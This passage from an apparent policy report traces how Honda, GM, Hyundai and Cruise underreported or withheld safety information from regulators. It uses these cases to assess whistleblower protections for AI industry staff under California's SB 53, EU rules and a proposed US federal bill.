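Honest errors can still favor a company. Honda's software dropped any file with a blank date or an untranslated code, so these mistakes always led to underreporting. After the audit, Honda decided to report all its death and injury files unless they were exempt for another reason. It also began comparing its new claims each quarter with those selected for NHTSA. It could have done this from the start, but a company has little incentive to look for errors that reduce what it reports.

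Other omissions seem less likely to be clerical errors. NHTSA staff told the inspector general's auditors that some manufacturers used phrases such as "strange odor" in field reports to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

Clerical errors also do not explain why Honda stayed silent after January 2012. Klein found that some people in the law department knew the reporting problem needed more work. He suggested that each may have thought someone else was handling it, but he did not reach a final conclusion. The department's privileged communications might have settled the question, but Honda withheld them from NHTSA.

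A carmaker that fails to file a required early-warning report is liable for a civil penalty, whatever the reason for the failure. At the time, the penalty was up to $7,000 a day. NHTSA therefore had to show only that Honda owed the reports and had not filed them, and Honda admitted both. The agency reached a settlement with Honda two months after opening its inquiry.

Ditlow (2015), in *CAS Statement on Honda $70 Million Fine*, called the penalty too small and urged the Justice Department to investigate. The consent order left that option open, but a criminal case under the TREAD Act would have required proof of intent to mislead. Prosecutors would have had to establish what Honda's staff knew and why they did not go back to NHTSA.

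## General Motors: an ignition-switch defect exposed through a lawsuit

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine stopped, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States because of such switches. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General.

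NHTSA had been receiving complaints about the ignition switch since 2003, and GM's engineers had known from the start of production that the key turned too easily. But GM recalled the cars only after the parents of a woman who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt sued the company and an engineer working for them took two switches apart.

### Two switches with the same part number

Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash in Georgia while driving her 2005 Cobalt. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet, the first explanation was driver error, but her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, learned from the car's data recorder that the engine had shut off. He then found service bulletins in which GM had told dealers that drivers could switch off the ignition by accident.

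Mark Hood, an engineer at McSwain Engineering in Florida, photographed, X-rayed and dismantled the switch from Melton's car but could not explain the failure. He then bought a replacement from a GM dealer for $30, according to *An Engineer's Eureka Moment With a GM Flaw*, theodp's Slashdot post about a New York Times article. The two switches had the same part number, but the new one had a longer plunger, the spring-loaded part that holds the key in position. NBC News' *GM Changed Ignition Part Without Telling Drivers, Regulators* reports that the difference was only about 1.6 millimeters. But turning the key out of "run" took 17.57 newton-centimeters of torque in the new switch and 9.24 in a 2005 switch, according to slides by McSwain Engineering (2014).

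GM strengthened the ignition switch in 2006 but kept the same part number. Its investigators assumed, as engineers normally do, that parts with the same number are identical, so they could not understand why the accident data looked so different before and after the 2008 model year. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who approved the change, had also approved the original switch, although it fell far below GM's specification.

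In a 2013 deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before trial), DeGiorgio denied ordering any change. He later said he did not remember authorizing it, according to Fortune (2014).

### Ten months from the finding to the recall

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014), GM staff knew by 2011 that airbags were repeatedly failing in Cobalts and that the switch might be the cause. That year the company's outside lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages because GM had neglected the problem for so long. The internal inquiry still made little progress, partly because DeGiorgio told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

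GM's outside lawyers called Hood's discovery a "bombshell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). But GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt, partly because staff did not immediately tell its recall committee about the fatal accidents. NHTSA learned of the defect from GM's recall notice, long after GM and the Meltons' lawyer knew that the switches differed.

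NHTSA then opened a "timeliness query" into whether GM had reported the defect late. The agency's *Special Order* of March 4, 2014 required GM to answer questions under oath within a month. The Justice Department began a criminal investigation into whether GM had obscured the defect in its dealings with regulators. GM later forfeited $900 million to the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *General Motors ignition switch recalls*.

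Valukas found incompetence and neglect rather than a cover-up. His conclusion warrants some caution because his law firm was already one of GM's outside counsel, according to Insurance Journal. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to NHTSA on the recalled vehicles. The group also said he had accepted GM's argument that this was only an airbag defect, although stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls.

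### What NHTSA had in 2007 and 2010

The clearest evidence came from a crash in Wisconsin in October 2006. A 2005 Cobalt left the road and hit a clump of trees, its airbags did not inflate, and two teenage passengers died. Keith Young, a state trooper, reconstructed the crash and concluded in February 2007 that the key had probably slipped to the "accessory" position, disabling the airbags. He had also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while moving.

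GM sent Young's report to NHTSA in June 2007. Two employees reviewed the file, and neither noted his conclusion about the switch. In a note included in NHTSA (2007), one analyst wrote that the driver failed to control the car, that nobody wore a seat belt, and that GM's response contained no allegation of a defect. Young had also told an NHTSA representative about his early findings in person in November 2006, according to NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'*. A separate crash investigation commissioned by NHTSA found in April 2007 that a slipping switch might explain the airbag failure. The defects office told the auditors that its staff did not review the report of that investigation.

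In September 2007 an NHTSA employee proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to inflate in Cobalts and Saturn Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the inspector general's auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. NHTSA's own airbag investigator had also argued that complaints about these cars were no more frequent than for similar models. The agency's head of enforcement disagreed with the panel, writing that the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". The office assigned the employee who had proposed the investigation to watch for new cases, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over the task.

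NHTSA had another chance in February 2010. Two employees read a report on a fatal 2009 crash in which a Cobalt's key was again in the "accessory" position, but neither shared the findings. New complaints that month led another employee to reconsider the 2007 proposal, but the employee dropped the idea after the airbag investigator calculated that the complaint rate was falling.

Complaint rates were reasonable to check but a poor guide to this defect. Some owners complained of stalled engines and others of failed airbags, and NHTSA's staff did not realize that one fault caused both. GM's engineers had made the same mistake in 2004 and 2005, when they treated stalling as an inconvenience.

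Inconsistent filing made the connection harder to see. GM filed one employee's account of the problem under "engine and engine cooling", a similar account under "electrical", and a service bulletin under "steering". When a 2003 complaint described an Ion that shut off at 65 miles per hour, NHTSA's contractors filed it under headlight switches.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Staff Report on the GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that NHTSA had ample information to identify a potential defect as early as 2007. Hindsight makes such judgments easier, but Young had stated the link between the switch and the airbags in writing at the time, and NHTSA's employees needed only to notice it and test it.

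NHTSA did its own review after the recall. It replied to the auditors that crash investigators now attended every meeting where the panel decided whether to investigate. It said staff would also look for cases where a symptom in one vehicle system might point to a dangerous failure in another.

### How GM answered questions about fatal crashes

NHTSA can send a carmaker a "death inquiry" to learn more about a death in an early-warning report. It sent GM inquiries about 17 of the 19 deaths that GM reported from 2004 to 2007 under components likely to be associated with the switch, according to the Center for Auto Safety's letter to GM investigator Anton Valukas about omissions from his report.

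In the inquiry that covered the Wisconsin crash, the regulator asked GM for the original claim, the police report and, "at your option", its assessment of what had caused the accident. GM supplied the documents. On the cause, it replied that its investigation had "not included an assessment" of each incident, and that assessments of claims might be legally privileged.

GM gave similar answers about other crashes, according to The New York Times' *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014). In some cases it wrote, "GM opts not to respond." One inquiry concerned Gene Erickson, who died in Texas in 2004 when a Saturn Ion hit a tree. GM told NHTSA that it had not assessed the cause, but a month earlier GM engineer Manuel Peace had concluded in an internal evaluation that the car had most likely lost power, which disabled its airbags. The driver, Candice Anderson, had a trace of the sedative Xanax in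 her blood and pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. She learned only around the time of the recall that she was not to blame.

NHTSA had made the question about causes optional, so GM could probably decline to answer it without breaking the law. Saying that it had made no assessment, when its engineer had made one, is much harder to defend. Erickson's family was suing GM at the time, so the company had a reason to avoid putting an admission in a government file.

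GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report, which contained the explanation GM had declined to give. According to Valukas, the people at GM who were investigating the airbags did not learn of the report until 2014, although it had been in the company's files since 2007.

### Why the lawsuit succeeded

In civil discovery each side can demand documents from the other, question its employees under oath and have experts inspect physical evidence. A judge can penalize a party that refuses. Governments can use the same tools when they sue, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

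NHTSA could also have compelled GM to produce information. But the official in charge of screening complaints told the auditors that his division generally did not use this power before opening an investigation, and three of his staff did not know they had it. The agency was therefore deciding whether to investigate without much of the evidence an investigation would have produced.

The Meltons' side also had a narrower task than NHTSA did. For the lawsuit, Cooper had to explain only one fatal crash, and he could pay an engineer to study one switch for as long as it took. NHTSA's staff were looking for trends across the whole American car fleet, and they usually wanted a pattern of complaints before they would investigate. In 2014 a single employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, spending seconds on each.

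Hood's most important step, comparing the original switch with a replacement, required no legal power because anyone could buy a replacement. At a June 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Tim Murphy noted that GM had not made this comparison in more than seven years of investigating the airbags. Discovery in the lawsuit mattered more for showing what the company had known and for putting DeGiorgio's denial on the record.

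Even so, discovery did not uncover everything. The Meltons settled with GM for $5 million, according to the ABA Journal. Documents that GM later gave to Congress showed that an engineer had told the supplier to make the switch harder to turn off accidentally, which he had denied in his deposition. The Meltons then reopened their case and settled again on undisclosed terms. Murphy asked whether GM's lawyers had deliberately withheld information in earlier lawsuits, and said Valukas's report did not answer the question.

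### Delay and secrecy in lawsuits

A lawsuit of this kind can begin only after someone is hurt and that person or their family suspects the product. Anderson had no reason to suspect the car when she pleaded guilty. In Melton's case, about three years passed between her death and Hood's discovery. Other families had made claims against GM much earlier. After someone was killed in a Cobalt in July 2005, the family's lawyer wrote that experts believed the airbags should have inflated, and NHTSA had that letter by April 2006. Neither that claim nor the Ericksons' lawsuit led to a recall.

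Even if a lawsuit uncovers a defect, regulators may not hear of it. Companies often ask for a protective order, which makes the documents and testimony they provide confidential. A judge may also seal evidence filed with the court. A settlement may forbid the injured person to discuss the case, as happened in some Firestone lawsuits. Nearly all large product cases end before trial, so the evidence can stay secret indefinitely, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019).

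Reuters examined the 115 biggest product liability cases consolidated in federal courts over 20 years. In 55 of them, the parties had filed information relevant to public health and safety under seal, as Claims Journal reported in 2019. Those cases combined nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits over deaths and injuries, according to Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019). Judges are supposed to weigh secrecy against the public interest, but they gave no explanation in 85 percent of the cases where such information stayed sealed, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (2019).

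These figures show that secrecy is common in the largest cases, but not how often it hid a defect that regulators didn't already know about, since sealed evidence can be relevant to safety without being new. The sample also leaves out ordinary lawsuits like the Meltons'. Reuters reported that allegedly defective products killed or seriously injured hundreds of thousands of people after judges allowed such sealing in just a handful of cases, but nobody can tell how many of those deaths and injuries earlier disclosure would have prevented.

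The plaintiffs' lawyers filed the sealed information in nearly all of the 55 cases. They have reasons to accept secrecy. Their duty is to their clients, and a company may hand over documents faster, or pay more to settle, if the documents will stay private. Challenging a protective order takes time and money, and mostly benefits people other than the lawyer's clients.

Companies have legitimate interests too. Levine (2019), a Reuters reporter who testified to Congress about the investigation, accepted that courts should protect private medical records and genuine trade secrets. Cortese, a retired lawyer who had long argued for confidentiality, made a broader case to Reuters. He said that discovery forces a company to open private files it would never otherwise have to publish, and that using them in a lawsuit does not make them public property. He added that confidentiality limits the cost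 of lawsuits and prevents negative publicity.

The argument about cost has some merit, because without a protective order a company might contest every document, and injured people would wait longer for evidence. Avoiding bad publicity is a much weaker reason to hide a dangerous defect. But most of these interests concern disclosure to competitors and the public, so a protective order could keep a switch's design confidential and still allow either side to send evidence of a defect to NHTSA.

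## Hyundai: an engineer's disclosures, and the protection AI staff have

In August 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington and told NHTSA that his employer was doing too little about engines that could seize up or catch fire. Kim already had Hyundai's internal documents through his job, whereas the Meltons had needed a lawsuit to get GM's. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million over late recalls and inaccurate reports. A year later NHTSA paid Kim $24.3 million, its first award to a whistleblower.

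People who work at AI developers may also know about incidents their employers have not reported. California protects them from retaliation in some circumstances, but it doesn't offer them a share of the penalty.

### What Kim took to Washington

Kim joined Hyundai in 1991 and worked on engine testing and planning. In 2015 he moved to the Quality Strategy team, which made decisions about recalls, according to a Taipei Times profile (2017). That September Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonata sedans in the United States. It told NHTSA that its Alabama factory had left metal debris in some engines. The debris could block the oil supply to a bearing, which could then fail and stall the car. Hyundai had improved the cleaning process in April 2012, so it recalled only 2011 and 2012 model-year cars.

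Kim thought this explanation was wrong. He cited a report his team had sent to Hyundai's management. He said it showed that the engine's design was also at fault and that the problem affected other models, including cars sold in South Korea. If he was right, Hyundai would have to fix every car with that engine, at a much higher cost. Kim gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about this defect and nine others. Hyundai denied his allegations and got a court injunction that kept reporters from reviewing the report.

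NHTSA already knew that the engines could stall. It had raised the issue with Hyundai in June 2015, and the company had replied that this was not a safety problem because a loud noise or a warning light usually alerted the driver first. But NHTSA did not know what Hyundai's managers in South Korea knew, which mattered because a carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. Insurance claims and complaints can show that engines are failing, but not when managers understood why.

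In its *Whistleblower Award Determination*, NHTSA wrote that Kim had explained how the Korean parent company made decisions for both Hyundai and Kia. His information also helped the agency disprove Kia's account of why it had not recalled its cars earlier. He supplied more documents and sat for several interviews over the following years. The agency removed the recipient's name from the published decision, but Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) reported that Kim's law firm confirmed it represented him.

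Hyundai recalled more models in March 2017, seven months after Kim's visit. The company attributed the recall to an increase in claims from owners of newer cars. The timing alone does not show that Kim prompted it. In May, NHTSA opened investigations into whether Hyundai and Kia had recalled too few cars and acted too late. The agency called Kim's information "a primary impetus" for looking into the companies' conduct.

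### Dismissal and reinstatement

Kim had first raised the problem inside Hyundai, but NHTSA found that he "was rebuffed". Moon reports in *Hyundai Engine Defect Whistleblower Instructor Kim Kwang-ho "Reported for Customer-First Value"* that Kim later said the company had a culture of justifying illegal practices as "tax avoidance, not tax evasion".

After his trip to Washington, Kim also spoke to South Korean regulators and journalists. Hyundai fired him in November 2016, accusing him of leaking trade secrets to the media. A South Korean government body ruled that he was entitled to whistleblower protection. Hyundai reinstated him but challenged the ruling. In May 2017 Hyundai and Kia said they would recall another 240,000 vehicles in South Korea, after the transport ministry ordered a recall over defects Kim had identified.

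That month Kim told a reporter that he would be "the first and last whistle-blower in South Korea's auto industry" because people had too much to lose. By 2022 he was lecturing on integrity for the country's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, whose chair admitted that South Korea had not treated or rewarded whistleblowers well enough.

### How NHTSA calculated the award

The consent orders of November 2020 required the companies to pay less than half of the $210 million in cash and to spend another part on safety measures such as a test laboratory and better data analysis. NHTSA deferred the rest, which the companies would owe only if they committed further violations.

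| | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in cash | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| To be spent on safety measures | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Deferred | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Total penalty | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

NHTSA concluded that the companies had been late to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information. Hyundai disputed the agency's assertions but agreed to settle.

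Federal law lets NHTSA pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, if the case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The agency gave Kim the maximum, 30 percent of the $81 million it collected in cash. Kim had asked for $41.1 million, 30 percent of the cash and the safety spending combined. NHTSA refused because the law refers to "collected" sanctions, and the companies had not paid the safety money to the government. If they fail to spend it and must pay it to the government instead, Kim will receive 30 percent of that too.

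NHTSA's reading of the law seems correct. The agency noted that it sometimes collects 30 percent or less of a total penalty, so an award based on the total could exceed what the government received. But this reading also makes an informant's reward depend on how NHTSA structures a settlement. Kim received less than 12 percent of the $210 million. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, objected that the reading gives the agency room to manipulate awards. NHTSA denied that it would do so, and said that required safety spending can help ensure lasting compliance.

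### NHTSA's whistleblower rule

Congress created the program in 2015 and told NHTSA to write detailed rules. The agency proposed them in 2023 and published the final version in the Federal Register in December 2024 as *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2024). Current and former employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can qualify. Their information must be new to NHTSA and concern a defect or violation, including a reporting violation, that is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

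Carmakers wanted NHTSA to require employees to report problems internally first. The agency requires this only if the company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation. It also rejected a proposal to give manufacturers time to act on an internal report before an employee could go to the government. Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024) says that directors and compliance staff can receive awards under the rule, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, limits their eligibility. The SEC worries that awards would tempt them to bypass the company's own investigations. NHTSA decided not to exclude them because they might have important safety information.

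The rule does not require first-hand knowledge either. A mechanic at a used-car dealership who keeps repairing the same fault could qualify. But awards can come only from penalties under the vehicle safety law. If the Justice Department recovers money for fraud based on the same facts, the informant gets no share of it from NHTSA.

The rule was due to take effect on January 16, 2025, but then became subject to the incoming administration's freeze on new regulations, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). The rule includes official forms for tips and award requests, yet in March 2026 NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still said that informants did not need to use a form. The page listed only one award, Kim's, more than ten years after Congress authorized payments.

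### What research on whistleblowers can show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker read interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing, how the person reported it and why.

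At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. Half first reported the problem inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, depending on whether unclear cases are counted as retaliation. Kim's experience was typical, since he reported the problem within Hyundai first and lost his job after going to a regulator.

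Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower program offer financial rewards, protection from retaliation and a way to report anonymously. They also want it to have enough staff to process tips and to advise people who are unsure whether to report. Their data cannot show that programs with these features work better, because every person in the sample succeeded in exposing something. To find out which features help, researchers would also need cases in which an agency ignored a warning and cases in which an employee stayed silent, both of which rarely become public.

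The lists also favor famous people. Only 13 percent of the sample sought anonymity, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Only four people in the sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the case for rewards rests mostly on other research. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the evidence is mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

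Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided some of these problems in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. They examined reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17 percent, more than either auditors or the SEC. In health care, where the False Claims Act often lets informants share what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large and supports the case for rewards. The study could not include frauds that nobody detected.

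Advocates of whistleblower laws often use a higher figure. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, write that whistleblower protections uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal for these figures. The numbers match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, whose members reported that 39.1 percent of the cases they had investigated first came to light through a tip and 16.5 percent through an internal audit.

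That survey covered "occupational fraud", in which people cheat the organization they work for, such as by stealing from it or taking bribes. The 40 percent is the share of detected frauds, mostly against employers, discovered through a tip, and many of the tips came from customers, suppliers and other outsiders. The figure does not measure the effect of legal protection. It is also weak evidence of how often employees expose their own company's violations, because a company that is the victim of a fraud wants to hear about it.

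An agency also has to recognize a good tip among many poor ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, although some awards were probably for tips from earlier years. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker say the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sort the tips.

### Who has protection under California law

California gives AI staff two layers of protection. An older labor law bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a manager. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law covers reports of SB 53 violations. If an engineer or a receptionist has reasonable cause to believe that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident, the developer may not punish them for telling the state.

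SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger, even if no violation is involved, but only if they are "covered employees". FindLaw's copy of the statute defines these as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The statute does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

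Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board.

Employees may struggle to report that their employer failed to file an incident report, because state law keeps these reports confidential and most staff will not know whether one was filed. LawAI argues that the law gives developers a reason to tell staff when they have reported, because this would prevent mistaken complaints. A bigger gap concerns incidents below the reporting threshold, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. An engineer who discloses one must rely on the protection for catastrophic risks, which applies only to covered employees.

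The penalties for retaliation are also small. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. An employee who has suffered retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. The courts may have to decide whether the employee can also recover damages. LawAI expects so, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory damages.

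### The dispute over SB 53's narrow scope

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The legislature narrowed the text in early September 2025, shortly before passing it. San Francisco Public Press compared the result with federal laws for aviation, railroads and motor vehicles, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Experts commissioned by California's governor recommended similarly broad protection in the AI industry.

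Critics say SB 53 fails to protect many people who could discover a problem. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, but the act protects neither these contractors nor outside evaluators. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy also objected to the catastrophic threshold, which she said would require a whistleblower to have "a crystal ball". That exaggerates the legal test, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But Rosenberg is right that few people can estimate whether a flaw in a model might kill 20 people or 60, and an employee who isn't sure may decide to say nothing.

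Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets and public attacks. LawAI mentions another advantage, which is that the staff responsible for safety are the most likely to make well-informed reports.

SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press, which weakens the argument about trade secrets. It protects disclosures to officials, managers and certain colleagues, who can keep a secret. The argument about expertise is better, but it doesn't explain why the law excludes a contractor who tests models for the same risks. Kim would probably have qualified under a rule like California's because he worked in the team that dealt with recalls, but he might not have if he had learned of the defect a year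 earlier, when he was an engine planner.

New York instead relies on an existing state law that protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of deaths.

### Europe and the proposed federal law

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel where people can report violations of the AI Act to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to protect people who report violations of EU law, was due to cover reports about the AI Act from August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch.

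Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the AI Office can follow up a tip by demanding information from the developer. Kim's documents were useful partly because NHTSA could make Hyundai and Kia answer questions about them. But an engineer in San Francisco who reports through the European channel would probably depend on American law for protection against being fired.

In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a matching bill. Congress had not passed it by July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues published their analysis of the text, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

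The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to punish protected disclosures.

The bill has a serious gap for unreported incidents because it covers only violations of federal law, and the American duties to report AI incidents are in state laws. To be protected, an employee who revealed that a developer had broken SB 53 would have to show that the disclosure also concerned a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues add that the bill seems to require proof that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They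 recommend removing this condition and adding violations of state AI laws. They also want the bill to cover staff of outside evaluation organizations, who do not work for the developer but may see that it has reported its test results selectively.

### Why AI staff may stay silent

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers informants a share of the penalty. Thirty percent of California's $1 million maximum would be only $300,000, while Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at the AI developer Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. Kim's award was large because NHTSA could impose large penalties. To attract AI staff with a similar program, California would have to raise its penalties or pay awards from another source.

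Between 44 and 57 percent of those engineers' pay was in equity (company shares or rights to them). Employees who leave or lose their jobs may forfeit equity they have not yet fully earned, and Gitau and colleagues say courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone they had signed it. OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it was removing such terms from its departure paperwork.

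Confidentiality agreements can discourage even lawful disclosures. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports (text on FindLaw). But employees have to work out whether they are covered, whether the danger counts as catastrophic and whether the law protects reports to the recipient they have in mind. A mistake could expose them to a lawsuit from a much richer company. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team, told the same committee that a potential whistleblower is alone against lawyers "set up to harm you if you make the smallest move incorrectly".

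Small teams make anonymity harder. If only eight people knew about an incident, the company will know that one of them wrote any report detailed enough to be useful. An anonymous internal channel does not solve this, because the people who investigate the report will recognize the events. An employee can leave out identifying details, but the authority then has less to investigate. The AI industry is also small and close-knit, as Beri and Baker observe, so a whistleblower may lose friends and job prospects as well as a job. Staff whose work visas depend on their employer may also have to leave the country.

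Some people therefore prefer to speak to journalists anonymously, as OpenAI staff did when they told Reuters about the company's agents on a German wiki. A newspaper can conceal its source better than a company's internal channel can, but SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. The state may learn of an incident only from the published story, without the documents or witness needed to prove that the company broke its duty to report.

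## Cruise: a crash report contradicted by video

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise briefed federal, state and city officials the day after the crash and did not volunteer to any of them that its car had dragged the pedestrian. But it sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it clearly to some city officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned from NHTSA what its own briefing had left out, so it did not need a whistleblower like Kim or a lawsuit.

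### What Cruise knew by the morning

The most detailed account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's taxi-like services.

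Within minutes of the crash, the Cruise car had transmitted a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, so executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in an internal channel with 77 employees that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been under it, he replied, "I believe so".

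Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., which at least 109 people attended in total. A 45-second video that showed the whole incident had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

The Nissan's driver caused the first impact, and only the Cruise car's second movement, when it dragged the woman, pointed to a defect in Cruise's software. The system mistook the crash for a side collision, after which the car was supposed to pull over, and it could have driven up to 100 feet. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, it stopped early because it detected a wheel fault, caused by one wheel spinning against the woman's leg. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Regulators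 who did not know about the dragging had no reason to question that decision. A month later, Cruise recalled all 950 cars with the software.

### What each authority heard and saw

Wood showed or tried to show the video at four meetings on October 3, while working from home with a poor internet connection. Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions.

| Authority | What Cruise said on October 3 | What officials saw that day | When they received the full video file |
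|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | summary without the dragging | full video, with connection problems | did not ask for it |
| NHTSA | summary without the dragging | video that cut out before the car moved again | October 3 |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | summary without the dragging | disputed | October 13 (DMV) |
| Public Utilities Commission | that the car stopped immediately, according to its analyst | no video | October 19 |
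| City transportation, police and fire departments | confirmed the second movement when asked | full video, several times | watched it on Cruise's shared screen |

The plan worked only at the last meeting, with the city departments. The video played properly, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the video before either, and one of them said that seeing the car move again was like a "jolt of lightning".

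If the video played clearly, viewers could therefore see the car move a second time without any explanation. But the dragging was visible in only one of the video's nine camera views. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president who watched the video with the mayor's transportation adviser, said she saw the car move again but did not notice the dragging.

### NHTSA: a video and a report that disagreed

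NHTSA had asked Cruise about the second movement in an e-mail that morning, before their meeting began. It asked how the car had moved "leading to the incident and following impact", and whether the car could tell that someone was trapped beneath it. The e-mail weakens Cruise's explanation that its staff were waiting for questions. The staff had also prepared an answer, and notes from their preparatory meeting show that Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

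Nobody gave the answer. After the meeting, Andrew Rubenstein, another Cruise lawyer, told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the full video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m.

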